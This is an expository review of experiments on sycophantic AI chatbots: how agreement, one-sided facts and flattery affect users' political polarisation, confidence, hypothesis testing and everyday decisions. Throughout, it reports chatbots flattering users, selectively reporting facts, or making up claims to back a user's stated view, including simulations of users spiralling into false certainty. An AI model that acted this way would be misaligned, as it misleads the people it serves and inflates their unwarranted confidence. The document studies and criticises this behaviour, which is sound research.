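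Developers may not reduce polarisation much by removing a chatbot's compliments. A dry chatbot that lists only the evidence for the user's side should polarise her about as much as a gushing one that lists the same evidence, though she would enjoy it less. Including facts that support the other side is more likely to work, but it is harder than changing the tone because it requires some judgment about which facts belong in a fair summary.

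### Bias that users do not see

Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although the researchers had instructed both to take a side. People in the quarrel experiments made the same mistake when they called an approving chatbot objective. The mistake is understandable, because a chatbot that lists evidence for gun control seems accurate to someone who believes the evidence supports gun control.

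Mistaking an agreeable chatbot for a neutral one may make its one-sided facts more persuasive. A listener who knows she is hearing one side can allow for what has been left out, but someone who takes the same facts for a neutral summary has no reason to. Yet suspicion gave people only limited protection. They thought the disagreeable chatbot was highly biased and still moved 2.28 points towards the middle, not much less than the 2.68 points they moved away from it for a chatbot they trusted. Perhaps people find a fact hard to ignore once they have read it, whatever they think of the source.

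The sycophantic chatbots also changed how people saw themselves. After talking to one about politics, participants rated themselves further above average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. Fogg and Nass's flattered players similarly thought they had done better at the animal game. The "overconfidence" in the paper's title covers this inflated self-image. The term is easier to defend here, because a short chat about healthcare is unlikely to have made anyone more intelligent, even if some participants were already above average. It is harder to defend for political opinions, since nobody can say how certain a person should be.

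People also preferred the sycophantic chatbots and chose them over the disagreeable ones. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* similarly found that participants were more inclined to return to an approving adviser.

### When the chatbot belongs to a party

Agreement does not always strengthen political opinions. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) asked 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to choose an issue that mattered to them and write out their position. GPT-4.1 summarised it, and participants corrected the summary and rated how much they agreed with it. They then discussed the issue for up to four exchanges with a chatbot that took the role of a Democrat or a Republican and either shared their position or opposed it. Afterwards they rated the summary again.

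The researchers found no evidence that the four chatbots differed in their effect on how extreme people's positions were. Agreement and disagreement had led to a gap of about five points in the gun control experiment, but here the researchers detected no gap.

The design may explain some of this. Participants rated a summary of their own words, so most probably began near the top of the scale, where an agreeing chatbot had little room to push them higher. That can't explain why a disagreeing chatbot failed to lower their ratings, but participants had also picked an issue they cared about and may have known the arguments well. A chatbot that speaks as a Republican is also openly partisan, so people may have discounted its facts more than those of a chatbot with no declared side. Kim and colleagues had no group that skipped the political conversation, so they would not have detected a change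 common to all four groups.

The party labels changed how people saw the parties. Before the chat, participants felt on average 47.5 points warmer towards their own party than towards the other. The table shows how ratings after the chat differed from those of people who had talked to an agreeing chatbot from their own party.

| Chatbot | Gap in warmth between the parties | Warmth towards the other party |
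|---|---|---|
| Other party, agreed | −5.29 | +4.27 |
| Other party, disagreed | −3.02 | +2.28 |

A disagreeing chatbot from the participant's own party also narrowed the gap in warmth, by 3.12 points, but mainly because participants felt less warmly towards their own party. The result for the disagreeing chatbot from the opposing party is doubtful. It disappeared when Kim and colleagues kept only participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance, and they suspect that the chatbot's instructions to stay civil produced some of the warmth.

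People who had talked to a chatbot that presented itself as a supporter of the other party and agreed with them also judged that party's position to be 11.3 points closer to their own than people in the comparison group did. A single conversation had changed their view of what the party's voters think. Whether users treat a chatbot as a single adviser or as representative of a group may therefore depend partly on how it introduces itself. A chatbot with a party label can work as social proof about that party even when the user's own opinion doesn't change.

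### After the conversation

Rathje and colleagues collected ratings after brief conversations, so their results do not show whether people were still more extreme a week later. A user's next conversation is often with another person, who may undo the change or add to it. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song and colleagues (2026) had people talk to a chatbot before an online discussion with others. People were significantly more likely to change their stance during the discussion if the chatbot had opposed them. Those whose chatbot had reinforced their view used more expressions of agreement with the people they met. This would be unexpected if an agreeing chatbot made people more combative, but people can sound agreeable in a discussion without changing their opinion.

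At least four weeks later, Kim and colleagues invited their participants to what looked like an unrelated survey, and 1,627 (82%) took part. They could no longer detect the differences in warmth towards the parties, or the impression that the other party was closer to people's own position than they had thought. The one effect they still found was that people whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them saw their party as further from their own position, by 3.89 points compared with 5.36 just after the chat.

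## The hidden number rule: how agreement raises certainty without adding knowledge

People in the political experiments grew more certain after talking to a chatbot that agreed with them, but the experiments could not show whether the added certainty was a mistake. Researchers can check this with a puzzle that has a known answer. Psychologists have long used one in which people try to discover a hidden rule about numbers.

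### Wason's task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fitted a simple rule. To discover the rule, they wrote down other sets of three numbers and their reasons for choosing them. After each set, he told them whether it fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

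The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six students got it right on their first announcement, 22 announced a wrong rule, and one never announced any. The most common wrong answer was that the numbers go up by two. Students whose first announcement was wrong had tried 3.7 sets on average, compared with eight for those who were right. Fifteen of the 22 had tried no sets that conflicted with the reasons they had written down.

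One 19-year-old tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, all of which fitted the hidden rule, and said the rule was to add two each time. When Wason told her this was wrong, she tried 2-6-10 and 1-50-99 and said the middle number was the average of the other two. Her next two answers also described equal steps, in different words. She finally tried a set with unequal steps, 1-4-9, and found the rule after 17 minutes.

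Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, call this habit of testing cases one expects to fit a "positive test strategy". They argue that it often works well. It fails in Wason's task because the typical guess lies entirely inside the true rule. Every set that goes up by two is also in increasing order, so a student who tried only such sets would always hear "yes". If the rule had been "three even numbers", the same student could have tried 1-3-5 and learned at once that her guess was wrong.

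Klayman and Ha also describe a version by Tweney and colleagues (1980) that greatly improved people's success. The experimenter labeled each set DAX or MED instead of answering "yes" or "no". Sets that fit Wason's original rule were DAX, and all others were MED. People still tested examples that they expected to fit, but now they did so for both labels. A set that someone expected to be MED could turn out to be DAX, which showed her that her idea of DAX was too narrow.

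Wason answered his students honestly, but they misled themselves by asking one-sided questions. A chatbot that picks examples to fit its user's guess could mislead her in the same way, even if she doesn't tend to ask one-sided questions.

### Advisers chosen because they agree

People also gain confidence from opinions selected to match their own. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) asked people to estimate the calories in various foods, then showed them other people's estimates and let them revise their own. According to the procedure quoted in *Echo Chamber Confidence*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, participants saw three estimates for each food. On half the trials, they read that the estimates were drawn at random from 100 made by earlier participants. On the other half, they read that the estimates came from those closest to their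 own first answer.

Advice raised confidence only when the advisers had been chosen because their estimates were close to the participant's own. Participants bet on their final answers 58% of the time after this advice and 42% after random advice, although their answers were more accurate in the second case. If a bowl of rice has 200 calories and someone guesses 300, the three closest of 100 estimates will be near 300 whatever most people guessed, so they cannot reveal her mistake. Three random estimates might, but they will probably also differ from each other, which is less reassuring.

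Yaniv and colleagues suggest that people notice how consistent opinions are and neglect how the opinions were selected. Participants in *The Illusion of Consensus* were equally confident whether or not several sources relied on the same evidence. In the calorie experiment, people were more confident in the worse evidence, even though the screen showed how the experimenters had chosen it.

Trusting agreement is sensible when advisers are independent and unbiased. Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier's *How wise is the crowd* (2025) reports six experiments with 1,197 people in Britain. Participants took agreement as a sign of accuracy, but less so when the advisers had a systematic bias, so people can allow for such bias. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, commenting online on their own related paper, suggest that the calorie participants did not do so partly because they had no cause to suspect a "conspiracy"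 among the advisers.

In that paper, *Exploiting the wisdom of others*, people who saw others' estimates before forming their own were more accurate than people who guessed first. Those who guessed first stuck too closely to their guesses. This is a reason for chatbot users to ask a question before deciding on an answer. Leaving any guess out of the question also helps, because a chatbot cannot tailor its evidence to a guess the user hasn't shared.

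### Examples drawn from the user's own guess

Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths turn this problem into a mathematical model in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Their user is a Bayesian reasoner, meaning that she changes her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, given her assumptions about where the evidence comes from. A conversation goes as follows:

1. She sees some evidence and forms a view of how likely each possible rule is.
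2. She tells the chatbot one guess, picking likelier rules more often.
3. The chatbot produces an example that fits her guess, without regard to the true rule.
4. She updates her beliefs as if the example had come from the world.

She makes her only mistake in the last step, and she can make it without wanting to be right or habitually favouring evidence for her own side.

A small version of Wason's task shows how much damage this mistake can do. Suppose only the even numbers from 2 to 20 are possible, and the user thinks two rules are equally likely. The narrow rule, "even numbers rising by 2", allows eight three-number sequences, from 2-4-6 to 16-18-20. The broad rule, "any even numbers", allows 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000, because the numbers can come in any order and repeat.

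She guesses the narrow rule, and the chatbot offers 8-10-12. If examples were random draws from the true rule, this one would have a 1 in 8 chance of appearing under the narrow rule and a 1 in 1,000 chance under the broad one. Her belief in the narrow rule therefore becomes

(0.5 × 1/8) / (0.5 × 1/8 + 0.5 × 1/1,000) ≈ 99.2%

But the chatbot picked 8-10-12 because it fitted her guess, and would have picked a similar set whichever rule was true. The example is therefore no evidence for either rule, and her belief should have stayed at 50%. If the broad rule is true, a set drawn at random from it would have had a 99.2% chance of ruling out her guess.

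### Why the average does not move

Batista and Griffiths also prove that, across many such users, the average belief in each rule does not change. The same example shows how this can be true even as each user grows surer. Suppose 1,000 users all begin at even odds. Half state the narrow rule and half the broad one, and each receives a set drawn from the rule she stated.

| Stated guess | Set the chatbot offers | Users | Belief in the narrow rule afterwards |
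|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow rule | Rises by 2 | 500 | 99.2% |
| Broad rule | Does not rise by 2 | 496 | 0% |
| Broad rule | Rises by 2 by chance | 4 | 99.2% |

The average is 504 × 99.2% / 1,000, which is 50%. Everyone is now almost certain, but about half are wrong, and the proportions would be the same whichever rule was true. If users had seen random sets from the broad rule instead, 992 of the 1,000 would have correctly rejected the narrow rule after one example.

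The average stays fixed only because users state guesses in proportion to their beliefs. Suppose instead that all 1,000 users think the narrow rule is 60% likely and state it as their best guess. They all then receive a set that rises by 2, and the average belief in the narrow rule goes from 60% to 99.5%. People usually tell a chatbot what they think is most likely, so in practice the average could move towards whichever answer was already popular. If that answer is wrong, the shift would take users further from the truth.

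### The experiment with five chatbots

Batista and Griffiths tested the model on 557 people recruited online. Each person saw 2-4-6, typed a guess at the rule and rated how likely it was to be correct, from 0 to 100. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then gave another set of numbers, and the person guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all. The true rule was that all three numbers must be even. Unlike Wason's students, participants could not propose their own sets, so what they learned depended on what the chatbot showed them.

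The chatbot had five versions. One gave sets that fitted both the true rule and the participant's guess, such as 8-10-12 for "increases by 2". Another gave sets that fitted the rule but contradicted the guess, such as 2-8-14. A third took even numbers from a random list prepared in advance. The last two, default and agreeable, had no instructions about which sets to show, but the agreeable one was instructed to praise the participant's thinking.

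| Chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence, first to third round (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Agreeable | 11.8% | not stated |
| Confirmed the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random sets found the rule five times as often as those who used the default chatbot, a difference too large to be chance. Most of them still didn't find it, but their confidence fell sharply, so they had learned that their first guess was wrong. People who used the default chatbot rarely found the rule and became slightly more confident in their answers. Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming chatbot and fell by 15.8 with the contradicting one.

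The agreeable chatbot's users found the rule twice as often as the default chatbot's users. The paper reports no test of that difference, but nothing in it suggests that praise made people worse at the task. Success depended on which sets of numbers people saw, much as facts mattered more than validation in the political experiments.

Contradiction helped less than random examples did, perhaps because each set contradicted only the latest guess. Someone who sees 2-8-14 will drop "increases by 2", but may decide that the rule is "even numbers in increasing order". With the numbers from 2 to 20, 120 sets fit that rule. If she first thought that rule and "any even numbers" were equally likely, seeing 2-8-14 would raise her belief in the narrower rule to about 89%. A random set such as 14-4-10 would refute both "increases by 2" and "even numbers in increasing order". A chatbot that always challenges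 its user would therefore help her less than one that shows her a fair sample of the evidence.

### How far the results support the model

The evidence is stronger for confidence than for discovery. The confirming and contradicting chatbots differed by 30 points in their effect on confidence, but by only 5.7 percentage points in how many people found the rule, and the second gap could be due to chance. Fewer people found the rule with the default chatbot than with the contradicting one. That difference was significant on a one-sided test, which checks only for a difference in the predicted direction, but would just miss significance on a conventional two-sided test.

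The paper also concludes that the default chatbot was statistically equivalent to the confirming one. For discovery rates, this means only that the two probably differed by less than 11.9 percentage points. That margin is wide for rates of 5.9% and 8.4%, and it exceeds the 8.2-point gap between the default and contradicting chatbots, which the paper counts as a real difference.

Dropout also differed between groups, with 16.1% of people given random sets leaving before they gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those given the confirming chatbot. If the people who left were those who felt lost, the random-set group would look better at the task than it was. But dropout is unlikely to explain the main result. Even if 16.1% had also left without giving a final guess, and all of them would have been wrong, the discovery rate would fall from 29.5% to about 25%, still four times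 the default chatbot's.

The 5.4-point rise in confidence with the default chatbot is harder to interpret. No group rated the same guess three times without seeing new examples, so some of the rise may come from answering repeatedly. The reason the chatbot showed the sets it did is also unclear. Batista and Griffiths suggest that it may have treated a guess as a request for supporting examples, or that training on human ratings made it tend to agree. It may also have continued the 2-4-6 pattern regardless of the person's guess. Researchers could check this by giving it the same opening numbers with different guesses and comparing the sets it offers.

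The stakes were also low, since the task took about five minutes and paid $1.10. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) used a more ordinary task, judging whether claims are true, to compare eight rhetorical patterns for AI advice. Confidence rose after advice in every pattern, including those that did not make people more accurate. The pattern people liked most produced no reliable gain in accuracy, so users' preferences would be a poor guide to which pattern informs them best.

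### Ideal reasoners who become certain of something false

The number game had only three rounds, and the chatbot's examples were always true. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated much longer conversations, some with a chatbot that also made things up. They wanted to know whether sycophancy could produce the reported cases in which users became convinced of outlandish ideas.

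Their simulated user starts at even odds on a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round she states an opinion, choosing "safe" or "dangerous" in proportion to her current belief. The chatbot privately receives two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and tells her about one. When it answers impartially, it reports one of the two at random. When it answers sycophantically, it makes whichever claim best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if the claim is false. She then updates her belief, assuming that every answer is impartial.

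Each claim is weak evidence that multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so she needs 12 more claims for the false answer than against it to become 99% sure of it. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral if she reaches that point within 100 rounds. They varied the share of sycophantic answers from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps and ran 10,000 conversations at each step.

Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot. They became more common as sycophancy increased, and the increase was statistically significant even when 10% of answers were sycophantic. When all answers were sycophantic, half the users spiralled. The chatbot was passing on no real evidence, so users tended to end up believing whichever opinion they happened to state first.

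The spirals reinforce themselves because a user who moves towards the false answer states it more often, and so receives more support for it. To isolate this loop, Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot that made random claims instead of flattering ones. Its users sometimes spiralled too, but less often, so false information alone did not account for the result. Real conversations show signs of a similar loop. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) reports that two-way influence between user and chatbot fits chat logs from delusional users better than one-way influence.

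### True facts and wary users

Two apparent remedies are to stop chatbots from inventing facts and to tell users about sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues tried both, separately and together. A factual chatbot could choose which of its two pieces of evidence to report but had to report it truthfully. A wary user knew how the chatbot picked its answers but not how often it was sycophantic, so she estimated how often as she went along.

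| | Trusting user | Wary user |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot may invent claims | Spirals increase with sycophancy, up to 50% | Far fewer spirals, but more than with an impartial chatbot when 10–50% of answers are sycophantic |
| Chatbot reports only true facts | Fewer spirals, but still an increase from 10% sycophancy upwards | Fewer than for a trusting user, but still an increase from 20% sycophancy upwards |

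A chatbot can mislead with true facts by choosing which of two to report. Suppose vaccines are safe and a user says they are dangerous. An impartial answer will support her 40% of the time. A factual but sycophantic answer will support her whenever at least one of the two facts does, which happens 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. Once more than about 42% of answers are sycophantic, each answer is more likely than not to support her false view.

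For comparison, Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate by Fanous and colleagues (2025) that leading models gave sycophantic answers 50–70% of the time. That figure comes from older models answering questions in medicine and mathematics, so it is only a rough guide to sycophancy in a long conversation about someone's beliefs.

The wary user did best against the most sycophantic of the chatbots that could invent claims. When a chatbot agreed nearly every time, she soon noticed and stopped learning from it. Sycophancy was harder to detect in a chatbot that agreed only some of the time, and ignoring that chatbot would have meant losing some informative answers. Factual chatbots misled her more than inventive ones did, probably because selectively chosen facts show fewer signs of bias than made-up claims.

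Someone can know another party's strategy and still be misled. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a known result in economics about a prosecutor and a judge. Suppose that 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone who is at least as likely to be guilty as not. With no further evidence, he convicts nobody. The prosecutor designs a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A flagged defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. He knows exactly how the test works and reasons correctly, yet he convicts 30 innocent people.

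### How ideal the reasoners are

The paper's title overstates the danger to careful thinkers. The trusting user does her arithmetic perfectly, but she wrongly assumes that the chatbot never takes her side. The user in Batista and Griffiths' model makes the same mistake, and nearly all of the dramatic results depend on it.

A reasoner whose assumptions are correct is much safer. If she starts at even odds, probability theory limits her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the wrong answer to 1 in 99, or about 1%. For the wary user, this limit applies to the average over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible, so her risk with a particular chatbot can be higher, but it cannot approach 50% at every level. Chandra and colleagues reply to this kind of point that even a small increase matters at scale, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

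The simulated users also have no source of information besides the chatbot. They never read a newspaper, ask a doctor or talk to a friend, any of which could give them evidence the chatbot didn't select. The model is therefore most relevant to people who learn nearly everything about a subject from a chatbot, and to beliefs that are hard to check elsewhere.

Real people may also respond to warnings differently from the wary user. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings on people seeking advice about personal conflicts. The labels changed how people saw the chatbot, apparently for the worse, and made them less dependent on it, but did not make them less susceptible to its influence. An ideal reasoner who learned that her adviser was biased would give its advice less weight, but these participants apparently did not. Conlon and Schwardmann,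 however, model users who do discount a slant they expect.

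## Thirty decisions: sycophantic advice that moderates

People discount advice even when they have no reason to think it is biased. In the usual experiment, someone estimates a quantity, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final answer. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that people give their own first estimate more weight than the adviser's.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, measured the discount with a simple ratio:

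weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Thirty students dated 15 historical events, saw another student's answer to each and could then revise their own. On average, they gave the other student's answer a weight of 0.27. At that weight, a student who first dated the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 and then saw the answer 1830 would settle on 1885. Weighting both guesses equally would have given about 1868, a year from the right answer. Even so, advice cut the average error from 56 years to 45. Yaniv suggests that people discount advice because they know the reasons behind their own opinion but not those behind the adviser's. A chatbot supplies its reasons, so people may discount its advice less.

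*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pools 129 datasets from 17,296 people. Participants moved 37% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description gave no sign of their quality, 32% when it suggested they were a poor adviser and 48% when it suggested they were a good one.

An adviser who repeats a person's estimate cannot change it under Yaniv's formula, but the agreement can change how sure the person is. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, ran six experiments in which people were especially likely to keep their first answer when the advice was close to it, and close advice raised their confidence the most. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, found the same pattern with good advisers who largely agreed, and warned that it can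 make overconfidence worse because most people are too confident to begin with.

This gives a more exact prediction than the research on group polarization. A chatbot that only agrees should make people more confident without changing what they decide. To make someone's decision more extreme, it would have to recommend going further than she already intended. If it agrees but also mentions a few points against her plan, she should become somewhat more moderate.

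### One decision from start to finish

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann tested how chatbot advice affects people's decisions, using 1,510 American participants. They took 30 tasks from an earlier study by Enke and colleagues, which kept them from picking tasks likely to produce a particular result. The tasks included estimating a tax bill, pricing two bags of coffee and splitting $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund. Each person did ten randomly chosen tasks.

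One task was the dictator game, in which a participant has $3 and can send any part of it to a stranger. The stranger receives double what she sends, but there is a 10% chance that the money gets lost, so each dollar sent is worth $1.80 to the stranger on average. She answers two questions to check that she has understood, then picks whether she is leaning towards "Send little or nothing" or "Send a substantial amount".

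The computer then assigns her to go straight to her decision, talk to a default chatbot, or talk to a more sycophantic one. Both chatbots had instructions to chat in a friendly way and keep replies to about two sentences. The more sycophantic one had one further instruction, to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning" and in their reasons. Half the chats used GPT-4o and half used GPT-5.2.

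If she gets a chatbot, a ready-made first message describes the game and gives her leaning. She can edit it before sending. They talk for two and a half to four minutes, and then she chooses an amount with a slider. She rates how certain she is that the best amount is within ten cents of her choice, and how certain she is that it is on her side of $1.50. She guesses what share of other participants sent more than $1.50, and earns a bonus if she is close. She then rates the chat and says whether she would like the same chatbot again. At the end of the study, the researchers carry out one of her ten decisions, so the $3 may be real money.

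Everyone did at least three tasks in each condition. For each task, Conlon and Schwardmann checked whether the chatbots had moved people who leaned opposite ways further apart or closer together.

### How one-sided the chatbots were

To measure sycophancy, Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations that could come up in the tasks. For the dictator game, these include the doubling and the wish to be generous on one side, and the risk of loss and the participant's own needs on the other. A language model then marked which considerations the chatbot had raised in each of the 10,019 conversations. It agreed with human raters 79% of the time, while the human raters agreed with each other 73% of the time.

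The share of points that supported the user's leaning was 62% with the default chatbot and 77% with the more sycophantic one. The default chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a given point with users whose leaning it supported than with users whose leaning it opposed. This gap is better evidence of sycophancy than the share of supporting points, because two people who lean opposite ways face the same problem, and the facts can't justify giving each of them mostly support.

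Two conversations about another task show how the chatbots differed. Three strangers each have $3 and secretly decide how much to put in a shared fund, which grows by a fifth and is then split equally. One man who leaned towards contributing little talked to the default chatbot, which agreed that the decision was risky and calculated that he would get back only 40 cents for each dollar he put in. But it also suggested a moderate contribution, and he put in $1.61. Another participant with the same leaning talked to the more sycophantic chatbot, which encouraged him to trust his instincts, and he contributed nothing.

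### The gap narrowed

Among people who didn't talk to a chatbot, those who leaned opposite ways ended up 1.03 standard deviations (SD) apart on average. The default chatbot moved both sides toward each other by about the same amount, which narrowed the gap by 0.22 SD, or about a fifth. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was about the same as with no chatbot.

The table shows changes relative to no chat. The first three rows cover the gap between people who leaned opposite ways, and the other rows cover everyone.

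| Change relative to no chat (SD) | Default chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in decisions | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Gap in confidence that the first leaning was right | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Gap in beliefs about what others chose | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Certainty about the final decision, tasks with a right answer | +0.16 | +0.17 |
| Certainty about the final decision, other tasks | +0.13 | +0.20 |
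| Size of errors, tasks with a right answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |

The estimate for the more sycophantic chatbot is −0.03, with a margin of error of about ±0.07. The experiment therefore rules out all but a very small average divergence, at least for this chatbot and these tasks.

The headline estimate may overstate the convergence, because three of the tasks offered only two options, such as cooperating or not. Someone who plans to cooperate on such a task can only switch to not cooperating, so any change of mind counts as convergence, even if the chatbot only confused her. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those three choices with ratings of how sure people were of each option, the default chatbot's effect fell to between 0.13 and 0.14 SD but remained statistically reliable.

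The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the change met even a lenient test of statistical reliability in only ten. By the same test it widened in one, the coffee task. With 30 tasks and that test, one or two would appear to diverge by chance alone. (In a task about carbon offsets, the researchers had mislabelled the buttons for the leanings. Leaving it out makes the average convergence slightly larger.)

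The more sycophantic chatbot affected people much as advice research predicts an agreeing adviser would. It had little effect on their decisions, but people who leaned opposite ways grew further apart in their confidence that their own side was right. They also became more certain of their final choices. A study that measured only decisions would have missed these effects, while measuring confidence alone would have overstated how much the chatbot polarised people.

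The default chatbot made people more certain too, but it also improved their accuracy on the seven tasks with a right answer. One task was to calculate the tax on a $50,000 income from a table of rates, which a chatbot can do once the user types in the rates. The more sycophantic chatbot's effect on accuracy is less clear. When the researchers account for differences between people and tasks, its improvement shrinks to 0.04 SD, which could be chance. Its users were still at least as certain of their answers as the default chatbot's users.

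With the same adjustment, the default chatbot's effect on beliefs about others grows in size to −0.11 SD, which is reliable. People tended to think that others would choose as they did, and talking to the default chatbot weakened that belief.

### What experts expected

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, mostly from economics, psychology and computer science, and asked them to predict the result. About 85% correctly expected a ChatGPT-like chatbot to be sycophantic, and 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would move people who leaned opposite ways further apart. Economists and computer scientists were about equally likely to predict this, and senior researchers did no better than the rest.

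Most of the experts who predicted convergence did so because they expected sycophancy to backfire, for example by making people suspicious of obvious flattery. If they were right, the more sycophantic chatbot should have brought people closer together than the default one did, but it had the opposite effect. Only 2.4% of the experts predicted both that the default chatbot would bring people together and that sycophancy itself pushes them apart. The survey mentioned sycophancy before asking for predictions, which may have made divergence seem more likely.

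### Other models, and what users wanted

The result would matter less if the default chatbot were unusually restrained, so Conlon and Schwardmann sent the ready-made opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including leading consumer models as of September 2026. Every model gave more supporting points than opposing ones. About three quarters were less one-sided than the default chatbot, and none was as one-sided as the more sycophantic version. One-sidedness has shown no clear trend since 2024.

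This comparison covers only first replies about these 30 tasks. When a reply contained no recognisable point on either side (27% of cases), the researchers counted it as evenly balanced, which makes models look more alike and less sycophantic. The comparison also doesn't show how the same models respond to someone describing a quarrel. In such cases, Cheng and colleagues found that older models took the user's side in most of the answers that took a side.

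Participants also did not want more sycophancy. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. About 65% of people wanted the same chatbot again, and this share was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic one, which could be due to chance. These gaps are small compared with the preference for GPT-5.2 over GPT-4o of 5 or 6 percentage points.

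In the experiments on quarrels and politics, people preferred the chatbot that agreed with them over one that challenged them. Here, the alternative already flattered them. People may like some agreement but gain nothing from more of it.

People could also harm themselves by seeking advice mainly where it misleads them. Before each of the first nine decisions, participants said whether they would rather chat about that task or a later one. They wanted chats more for complicated tasks and tasks with a right answer, and less for moral ones. The default chatbot narrowed the gap by about 0.20 SD whether or not people had wanted a chat.

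### Subtracting an expected slant

Most of what the default chatbot told people supported their own side, yet they moved away from that side. Conlon and Schwardmann propose that this happens because users expect the slant and correct for it. Someone who knows that a friend praises everything hears "quite good" as "mediocre", and a chatbot user might do the same.

In their model, the change in the gap between two users who lean opposite ways is

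change in gap = w × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − original gap]

Here w is the weight that users give to the advice, after subtracting the slant they expect. Suppose two users are each splitting $1,000 between savings and a stock fund. One plans to put $700 in the fund and the other $300, so the gap is $400. The chatbot's own information points to $500, but it shifts its advice $100 towards each user's preference, suggesting $600 to the first and $400 to the second. The table assumes that both users give the advice a weight of one quarter.

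| Actual slant | Slant users expect | Advice given | Advice after subtraction | Final amounts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | $600 and $400 | $500 and $500 | $650 and $350 | $300 |
| $100 | $0 | $600 and $400 | $600 and $400 | $675 and $325 | $350 |
| $300 | $100 | $800 and $200 | $700 and $300 | $700 and $300 | $400 |
| $400 | $100 | $900 and $100 | $800 and $200 | $725 and $275 | $450 |

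When users expect the full slant, however large, they recover the chatbot's information and move closer together. The third row resembles the more sycophantic chatbot, whose extra, unexpected slant cancels this convergence. If the unexpected slant is larger still, users move further apart.

The second row shows a weakness in the argument. The users in that row subtract nothing from the advice, but they still move closer together, because $600 is less than the first user had planned and $400 is more than the second had planned. Convergence therefore doesn't prove that users subtract a slant, since it happens whenever the advice, even taken at face value, is less extreme than the user's plan.

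Conlon and Schwardmann cite a difference between users as support for the model. With the default chatbot, people who used AI at least weekly, and so should know what to expect, moved 0.26 SD closer together, compared with 0.10 SD for those who used it less. That fits the model, but frequent users also found the chats much more useful and may have given the advice more weight. In the example, users who take the slanted advice at face value and give it a weight of one half end up at $650 and $350, the same amounts as the users in the first row.

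Some earlier results also make subtraction doubtful. Participants in the study by Rathje and colleagues thought the sycophantic chatbot was unbiased, and people don't subtract a bias they haven't noticed. In another experiment, warning labels about sycophancy didn't make people less susceptible to it. To test subtraction directly, researchers could tell some users, truthfully, how often a chatbot sides with the people it talks to, and then check whether they discount its support by the right amount. Until then, subtraction is a reasonable but untested explanation that fits the data.

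### Other explanations

People moved further from their first leaning when the default chatbot raised a larger share of opposing points and when it stated more facts. On tasks with a right answer, they also moved further when it mentioned a number close to that answer. Among the measures of sycophancy, the share of supporting points predicted the size of the convergence best and flattery predicted it worst. This agrees with the political experiments, in which one-sided facts had a larger effect than validation.

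Conlon and Schwardmann looked for signs of several other mechanisms:

- **Time to think.** A chat might help by making people pause. But longer chats did not produce more convergence, and neither did chats in which the chatbot asked more questions.
- **Novelty.** People may already know the arguments for their own side, so the opposing ones could count for more. In fact, supporting points seemed to count for at least as much.
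- **Flattery as a sweetener.** Praise and support might make criticism easier to accept. If so, opposing points should have worked better in chats that also contained more supporting ones. They didn't, and the same was true of facts.

The result on flattery does not support the common defence of agreeable chatbots that people would ignore a blunter one, although the experiment had no blunt chatbot for comparison. These analyses are also weaker than the main result, because the researchers did not control what the chatbots said in each conversation. For example, a person's doubts may lead her to ask about the other side, and so get more opposing points, and may also lead her to change her mind.

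The chatbots' instructions mentioned a research study and asked for short replies, and either might have made them less sycophantic than usual. Removing each instruction left the share of supporting points in first replies about the same. The default chatbot brought people's views closer together whether it ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. When instructed to be more sycophantic, GPT-4o still narrowed the gap by about 0.1 SD, but GPT-5.2 did not.

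### Why other experiments found harm

The comparison group explains part of the conflict. Conlon and Schwardmann's no-chat control shows that the more sycophantic chatbot failed to bring people together but did not push them further apart. If they had compared only their two chatbots, they would have found a gap 0.18 SD wider after the more sycophantic one, and could easily have concluded that it drove people apart.

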